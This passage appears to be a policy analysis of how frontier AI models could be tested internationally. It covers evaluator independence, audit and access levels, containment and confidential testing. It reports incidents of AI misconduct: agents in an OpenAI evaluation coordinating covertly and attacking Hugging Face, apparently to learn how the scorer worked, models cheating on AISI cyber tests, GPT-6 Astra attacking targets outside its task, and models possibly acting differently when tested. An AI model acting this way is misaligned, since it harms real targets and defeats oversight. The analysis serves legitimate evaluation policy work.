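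Testing just before release shows most accurately what customers will receive, but the results can go out of date quickly because developers keep training their models and connecting them to new tools. The Commission treats later versions by the same developer as the same model and expects the developer to assess risks throughout the model's life, including before key decisions. This avoids disputes over whether an update counts as a new model, but it doesn't specify which updates need a full test.

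When another company modifies a model, the Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot know that figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 instead. Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so this indicator would miss one of the changes that testers worry about most. A better rule would also trigger retesting when a model's safeguards are weakened, when it gains powerful new tools, or when its score jumps on a short screening test.

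### Who may change an agreed threshold

Any of these thresholds will become outdated, and the EU shows that even a group with common institutions may be slow to update them. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects, normally within three months. According to its FAQ, the Commission "must" adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Yet Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

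Raising the threshold would let the Commission's evaluators concentrate on the strongest models. It would also exempt some smaller models from testing just as training methods were making them more capable. Developers also benefit from predictable rules, since they plan large training runs well in advance and may not know which rules will apply when the runs finish.

In California, a state department advises on changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass them. Under the American order, the NSA's director can change the threshold much faster, and outsiders may never know. If an international agreement copied that arrangement, each government would have to accept a threshold set in secret by another.

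Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to an annex takes effect without a new round of ratification if the convention's Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides. States could put the general duty to test in a treaty and the compute figure, screening tasks and danger levels in a similar annex. Ninety days is still long compared with the gap between model releases, so the treaty might also let a scientific panel require a test of a particular model immediately, while members consider whether to change the rule for everyone.

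## Evaluators and their independence

The September call and the Paris Call both ask for evaluators who are qualified and independent, but neither defines those terms. Few people are both, because many of those best able to judge a cyberattack work for intelligence agencies, and many of those who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

### Who could run the tests

| | Source of money | Access to secret knowledge | Technical capacity | Main conflict of interest |
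|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National institutes** | Taxes | Some, through other agencies | Depends heavily on budget | Their government may want its own companies to win |
| **Intelligence agencies** | Taxes | The most | Strong on cyberattacks | They may want to keep a new attack method for their own use |
| **Non-profit evaluators** | Donations, developers or both | Little | Skilled but small | They need developers' permission to see unreleased models |
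| **Commercial evaluators** | Clients' fees | Little, unless staff hold clearances | Can grow with demand | They want repeat business |
| **Industry-funded standards body** | Members' fees | Depends on its links with government | Can pay more than a government | Members may write lenient rules |
| **Rival companies** | Their own revenue | Few state secrets, but deep knowledge of frontier models | Probably the strongest | They gain from a competitor's delay and from its secrets |
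| **International team** | Contributions from states | Only what members agree to share | Can draw on several institutes | Members may protect their own developers |

Money limits how deeply evaluators can test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that a basic outside assessment costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. Suppose five developers each release three major models a year. Basic assessments of all fifteen would cost $4.5 million to $9 million, or 45% to 90% of CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million. Deeper ones would cost at least $15 million, more than CAISSI's entire budget. The British institute, with a budget about eight times as large, could afford them. A government's costs may differ from a private auditor's fees, so these sums are only a rough guide.

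An international team would have an additional problem because, as Brundage and colleagues note, export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. In June the US government used such controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. A team of British, French and Japanese testers would have needed an American exemption before it could start. The team could let only cleared members see the most sensitive material, but the other members would then have to take part of the result on trust.

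### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but White House officials have gradually gained influence over it. The White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign in April 2026, days after he arrived, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out Executive Order 14409. The newspaper's unnamed sources also said the White House had told the centre to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

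In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

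The request for informal reports to a White House office, which the Associated Press revealed in November, would tie the centre closer still. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, according to the agency's story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It sent a statement about the new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers, and continued American leadership.

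Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. Both could be right. A testing office can brief the White House every day and remain independent if its director controls the methods and the wording of the findings. CAISSI has no permanent director, and officials outside the centre have already decided whether it may publish. None of these reports claims that anyone changed a test result, but while CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if someone did, and neither could a foreign government asked to rely on an American result.

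### The NSA as standard-setter and verifier

The Federation of American Scientists objects to letting the NSA's director both set the cyber standard and decide which models meet it. If the agency's benchmark contained a faulty task that no model could complete, for example, scores would be too low and some dangerous models would escape the label. The same people who had approved the task would also review those scores.

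The federation proposes research centres such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and contracts with the Department of Defense. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

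A review by the research centres would probably catch technical errors, though it would take some extra time and money. It would do less to ensure independence from the government, because the centres depend on Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. A centre might hesitate to embarrass its main customer. A second opinion from a security-cleared team in an allied country would be harder to influence, but the US government would have to share the benchmark with that team.

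### Evaluators whom the companies choose

Most private evaluators of frontier models are small non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Demand for them rose quickly in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access and Trump's accord encouraged companies to hire external auditors. Nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story copied by Formosa Deportiva, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

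Publication soon became a point of dispute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

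A company can have a legitimate reason to redact a report, since a description of how a model works may be both a trade secret and evidence about its risks. But when the company decides what to redact, readers cannot tell how much evidence it has removed. An outside arbitrator who could read the full report would be a better judge, and Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for such disputes.

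A company's staff also need to be able to talk to its evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what information was shared, but either way the dispute could discourage staff from answering evaluators' questions. Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would reduce that risk.

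Commercial evaluators also have ties to companies whose models they test. The startup Gray Swan, for example, develops safety tests with the chipmaker Nvidia. It pays for its own public tests and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. In those tests, an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% probability of compromise across 15 attacks, so Gray Swan evidently didn't protect its partner. This is less reassuring about unpublished tests, because a client could bury a bad result.

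Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting group Accenture. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, because a firm that hopes to sell a company other services has a reason to audit it leniently. Under that rule, Accenture would at least have to disclose its other dealings with Anthropic.

### Companies testing each other

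Rival companies could make up for the shortage of expertise by testing each other's models. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Each would have accessed the other's models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, and neither would have kept the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the original report, adds that the terms excluded unreleased models, so the plan would not have produced any pre-release tests.

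Press accounts conflict on the status of a deal for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's AI. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described ongoing negotiations. But the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, placed the plan in "the recent past". Two days after Rai's article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary, so the evidence is weak, but The Information's wording fits an abandoned plan better than an ongoing one. Neither company has announced an agreement.

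Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation by distillation. A promise not to keep data helps only if someone can check it. Liability is another obstacle. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised concerns. That could make the company more careful, or persuade its lawyers never to let a rival test its models.

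A binding regime could oblige every developer to take part, which would remove the penalty for going first but not the conflict of interest. OpenAI could delay a competing launch by exaggerating a fault, and Anthropic could retaliate at the next test. Or the two might go easy on each other and use their joint approval to keep smaller companies out. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has made the related complaint that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety would let them write the rules for everyone else. The same concern applies to an industry-funded standards body such as the one Demis Hassabis proposed.

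Competition law is another obstacle to such cooperation. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that coordination between the laboratories could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei asked the US government to consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. Exchanging test results is easier to defend than jointly delaying a product, but a test that leads both companies to delay could look like a joint delay. The safest use of a rival's staff is probably to let them suggest attacks to a neutral evaluator, who runs the test and writes the report.

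### Accreditation and levels of assurance

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation community set up an accreditation programme, with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates in specialities such as biosecurity. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above the programme. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

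The AI version would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could, for example, check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, to stop any one government from capturing the body. This is closer to an international certifier than anything in the Paris Call, but its penalties would have no force without laws in the main countries.

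The paper recommends barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, requiring waiting periods for people moving between auditor and company, and limiting how much an auditor relies on one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to meet a 10% limit, or seven to meet a 15% limit. There are hardly that many frontier developers, so the limit may have to be higher, according to the paper. The laboratories' fear of leaks makes reliance on one client even harder to avoid. One measure under discussion in October would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluation firm with few staff could come to depend on a single customer.

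Accreditation shows who is competent to audit, and a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels shows how much confidence a particular audit deserves. The dates below are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What auditors could conclude | What they could still miss | When feasible | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks to a few months | They found no glaring problem in one system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
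| **2: moderate** | Months at least | The company followed its procedures in the areas they examined | Problems elsewhere; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| **3: high** | Several years | The company hid no training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| **4: very high** | Continuous | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

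The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 takes months, so an auditor could not finish within the executive order's 30-day window without starting earlier. The voluntary White House Accord encourages companies to hire an external auditor but does not specify a level. A company that hired an auditor by the end of December for a three-week check would meet the deadline as fully as one that opened its records for a year.

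States that distrust each other would need level 4, which the paper calls "treaty-grade" and suggests for checking an agreement between the United States and China. It involves several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections and perhaps staff from more than one country. In January the paper described level 4 as infeasible, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely on weaker evidence or wait for better methods. The paper's dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that large investments begin quickly. Some of its many authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could gain work from mandatory audits, which is a reason to have somebody else set the required level.

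### Tests that reach real targets

An evaluator can also cause the kind of harm its tests are meant to prevent. In July 2026, models in the British institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

The same month, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* lists the attack among the events that led to the autumn's safety debate. METR investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

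A testing regime would therefore need containment rules for evaluators, and for developers who run such tests themselves. Cyber tests should normally take place on mock networks with no route to the internet. The controls should run on machines that the model cannot reach, and agents should be able to communicate only through channels that the testers can read. Someone should watch each test live and be able to stop it. Before the first run, a separate team should try to break out of the test environment. If a test needs the internet, the evaluator should allow access only to listed addresses whose owners have agreed.

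These precautions make tests less realistic. A model that normally searches the web for tools may do badly on a sealed network, so the evaluator could underestimate its abilities. A regime could start every model on a sealed network and allow wider access only if the first results left an important question unanswered.

Liability is harder to settle when several countries are involved. If an American company's model escaped during testing in London and disabled a hospital's computers in Toronto, the hospital could blame the testers for weak controls or the developer for failing to mention that the model had escaped before. If the testers worked for a government, state immunity might complicate a claim in a Canadian court. A treaty could make testers responsible for breaking containment rules and developers responsible for withholding known dangers. States could fund compensation for cases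 in which both had followed the rules, so that the hospital would not have to wait for the dispute to be resolved.

Unlimited liability would drive away small evaluators because their fees are tiny compared with the damage a model could do. Brundage and colleagues favour a "safe harbor", legal protection for auditors who test in good faith and follow established practice. They mainly want to protect auditors from developers' lawsuits and account suspensions, and they warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. If the protection is extended to accidents, it should depend on whether the evaluator met the containment rules, and insurance or a government guarantee should cover the remaining liability.

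Evaluators would also have to report incidents quickly, and the Hugging Face attack shows why the timing is difficult. Hugging Face disclosed the 11–13 July attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report within 24 hours of confirming an incident would have started too late. The duty should start when a tester sees signs that a model has left its permitted area, even if nobody yet knows what it has done.

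The evaluator should first call the organisation under attack, which may still be able to limit the damage. The evaluator should then tell the developer, the national authority and any other institute testing the same model, because that institute may be about to give the model the same opportunity. Logs should go to an investigator who does not work for the evaluator. In October the Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must report security incidents, but an international regime would need to require the same of government testers, even when their superiors would prefer to keep an incident quiet.

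## Access that evaluators need

Evaluators can examine only what a developer shows them, however skilled and independent they are. Outside auditors of leading models have mostly had black-box access, which means they send the model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to be able to inspect and change a model's inner workings (white-box access) and to see the developer's records of how it built and tested the model.

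*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits, arguing that they carry less risk than deeper access and give faithful evidence of how a system would behave in practice. It treats black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more, so its disagreement with the first paper is limited. The claim about faithful evidence has become harder to defend, since recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently.

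### From the finished product to the developer's records

A tester can query the finished product to find out whether an ordinary customer could get harmful help from it. Testers need to do this even if they have deeper access, because tests of the model alone don't reveal faults in the filters around it. But when the model refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or is only declining to use it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

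A developer can show testers whether safeguards are hiding a model's abilities by supplying a version without trained refusals, or by switching off its classifiers, the separate filters that check requests and answers. Without this access, a tester may mistake a strong filter for a weak model, and the mistake will become obvious only when someone finds a way around the filter.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it helps a tester see whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it, refused or held back. The full transcript can also expose false successes. In July 2026 AISI, the British institute, reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who saw only the final scores could have mistaken some of that cheating for skill. But the written reasoning may leave out part of what led to an answer, so innocent-looking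 reasoning is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Token probabilities help with rare behaviour. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer of *n* tokens is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*n*,

where each *p* is the probability of a token given the text before it. Suppose that a particular dangerous answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, since 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905. A million requests from the public would produce it about 100 times. With the token probabilities, the tester can calculate the risk without waiting for the answer to appear. The formula covers only one exact wording, so the chance of getting the same information in some form is higher.

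Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It lets evaluators see what the model could do if an attacker retrained it, which is essential for open-weight models and those that customers can fine-tune over the internet. In October 2026, for example, AISI published a study of open-weight models that work with proteins. In that study, filtering hazardous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A tester who could only query the models would have seen the safeguard work but missed this weakness.

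Access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) lets a tester look for hidden behaviour. Suppose someone has trained a model to sabotage code whenever its input contains a secret five-word phrase. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible phrases, far too many to try. A tester who can see the activations may be able to find signs of the hidden behaviour without guessing the phrase. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. The methods are still new, however, and an internal pattern that looks like deception could be something else.

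The developer's training records and internal test results help a tester judge whether the company's evidence supports its safety claims. They may reveal that nobody tested a subject, or that a reassuring score came from a model with its safeguards on. Companies can share much or little of this evidence. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful context, but METR would have needed the methods and transcripts to check it.

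Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it in three levels:

| | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Questions and answers, which can include versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk |
| **AL2** | Also fine-tuning on the tester's data, token probabilities and a limited view of activations | Substantial, such as test methods and the measured performance of filters | Significant jumps in capability |
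| **AL3** | Full access to activations and filters, and more control over fine-tuning | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and attack transcripts | Step changes in capability, or cases in which the release decision depends on the result |

The access levels are meant to clarify the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in practical terms. The European Commission can also demand access by law.

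The last entry in the table matters a lot for international testing, because many of the multilateral proposals would let a bad result delay a release. The release decision would then depend on the test, so AL3 might be suitable every time. In January 2026, outside evaluators were often still limited to black-box access.

### Testing Astra without its filters

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with the model's cyber classifiers off. The tests looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. AISI ran them in a simulation, so the model could not harm a real project. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for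 GPT-5.5.

OpenAI designed its normal safeguards to block this behaviour, so a tester limited to the finished product would probably have learned that the filters worked, but not that the underlying model was more inclined than its predecessors to attack when it shouldn't. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. The transcripts, unlike the rates, showed that it sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An engineer could use that finding to change how agents ask for permission.

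OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Both findings could be correct, since a model might behave better in everyday programming but worse on hacking tasks. A government that saw only OpenAI's figures would have seen much less cause for concern.

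AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed its surroundings were simulated and acted differently as a result. This worry is realistic, because in April an AI agent in a closed test environment on AISI's own research platform worked out the institute's name despite measures to hide it. More realistic tests carry a different risk. According to OpenAI, AISI had allowed internet access in the July tests that went wrong to put the agents in conditions closer to a human attacker's.

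On 1 December AISI reported another test with safeguards disabled. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. No people were defending the network during the attacks, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. The result therefore measures what the models can do against automated defences and doesn't show that they could evade a capable security team.

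### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a tester who gets a model without safeguards sees it at only one point in time and knows little about how its developer trained it or uses it internally. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see what such testers miss, and in September Amodei and Altman both promised them access similar to an employee's.

In a small pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them and supplied devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had fixed, though the evaluators had not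 verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently.

Anthropic's arrangement, announced on 15 October, gives evaluators more freedom. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

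Excluding architecture matters because a model's design can affect how easily anyone can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other developers, but will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Anthropic's staff therefore decide when an outsider needs the information.

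METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. Organisations in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report.

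Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's access to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but a bank cannot refuse the examiner its regulator sends, whereas Anthropic chose METR and wrote the access rules itself.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice an attempt. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement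 with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests; and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of a model "based on what each evaluation needs". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that this access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. On the published terms he has a good case, because someone given material for an agreed project can investigate it deeply but is less likely than an employee to find a problem nobody thought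 to include.

By early December, both companies had outside evaluators at work, and METR's access at Anthropic was the closest to what Amodei and Altman had promised. The reported terms do not require either company to delay a release until the evaluators finish, or to give the evaluators' findings to a government.

### Keeping the model and the test secret

Deeper access could expose a developer's weights and trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they acknowledge that even token probabilities can help someone reconstruct parts of a model's design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another. To reduce that risk, METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

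A developer can protect a model's weights by keeping them on its own servers and letting testers fine-tune the model or inspect some activations through an API. For more sensitive work, testers can use the developer's computers on its premises and leave with only the results. Many industries handle confidential inspections this way, with escorts, temporary accounts and records of every file opened.

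These methods protect the company better than they protect a government tester. If officials use the developer's servers to ask a model questions based on secret knowledge of weapons design, the company could read the questions. Moving the model to a classified government site avoids this, but the company then has to trust the government with its weights. An international test makes this harder, because the developer and the country that wrote the questions may both be unwilling to show their material to every participant.

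A secure enclave could let a developer and a tester run a test without showing each other the model or the questions. It is a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The two sides first agree on a program and on what it may report. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, and the tester supplies the encrypted questions. Once the chip has confirmed that it is running the agreed program, both sides release their keys, and the program runs the test and outputs only the agreed result. CAISI has worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, on methods that hide the test from the developer and the model from the tester.

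Another technique is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. That is manageable for a list of questions but harder for long tests. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack on AISI's simulated company lasted more than 15 hours and used 73 million tokens.

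A sealed test also reveals only what the parties agreed in advance to share. If the Astra tests had produced only a success rate, AISI would not have discovered the confusion over permission. Confidential methods therefore suit fixed sets of secret questions, such as those on weapons design, much better than open-ended investigations of how a model behaves. Both sides must also trust the company that made the chip, which could be difficult in a test involving rivals such as the United States and China.

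Even with encryption, foreign testers would face a legal problem. The June order against Anthropic would have barred even a British evaluator who could query a model without seeing its weights. A multilateral agreement would need a standing exemption for named evaluators. Without one, the country with the most developers could end the testing by changing its export rules.

### What an agreement would have to guarantee

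An evaluator with excellent access can still produce a poor test if it has only a few days. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, or about four weeks, which is nearly all of the American order's 30-day window. Outside evaluators had only about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less can usually identify obvious weaknesses but lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer testing period may delay a launch, and the model may change before the period ends. An agreement could count the period from when testers first have working access, and require the developer to let them repeat the most important tests if it later makes a major change to the model.

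Computing budgets affect results just as much. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. GPT-6 Astra's median time to break into the simulated company was 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. The median cost was $429, so twenty such runs would cost less than $9,000 but take about 35 days if run one after another. A developer could therefore weaken this test by refusing to let the evaluator run several copies of the model at once.

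Testers also need help from the developer's engineers, because a wrong setting can make a strong model look weak. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated contact person at each company. METR has asked for more, including private interviews with staff. A company escort at interviews may protect trade secrets, but employees may be reluctant to describe problems in front of the escort. An agreement should therefore allow private conversations and specify which subjects are off limits.

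Evaluators should be able to disclose what they could not examine and how much the company removed before publication. METR can do this at Anthropic but could not in the summer pilot at OpenAI. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A multilateral regime could send the full report to the participating governments and publish a version without trade secrets or instructions useful to attackers. The developer would need time to fix a serious fault before the public version appeared.

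Researchers have wanted protection from retaliation for years. Speakers at a 2024 workshop, described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), called for the kind of safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues favour. A safe harbor would do little to stop a company from quietly declining to invite a critical evaluator back. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) already face a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. If a public body assigned evaluators to each model, a developer could not punish a critical evaluator by choosing a different one.

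The developer's employees need protection too. CNBC reported that, after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. An agreement could protect staff who use a secure channel to give an authorised evaluator information relevant to its task, while still letting the company discipline anyone who passes the same information to a competitor.

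## Whether one country's test results can stand in for another's

A developer cannot give every interested government a month with an unreleased model and private interviews with its staff. If ten national institutes tested the model one after another, each taking the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests, the launch would slip by 200 business days, or about nine months. Testing in parallel would be faster, but all ten would need help from the same engineers at once. It would be simpler for one institute to run the test and the other nine to accept its result. The nine could safely do this only if they would have got roughly the same result themselves.

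### Three joint testing exercises

Members of the International Network have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to compare methods. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full account of the second, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full account of the third.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
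|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain | The same nine |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed; two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| **Languages** | Fourteen in one of the three tests | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| **Tasks** | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking challenges |

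The United States is on neither 2025 list of participants, although the hacking tests in the third exercise used software that CAISI wrote. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise.

According to NIST, the three teams in the pilot met weekly and knew that leading models already scored close to the maximum on some of the chosen tests. Such tests don't distinguish well between strong models, but the teams wanted to learn how to run a test together. Techniques for optimising a model could affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. One common technique stores the weights with less precision so that the model runs on fewer chips.

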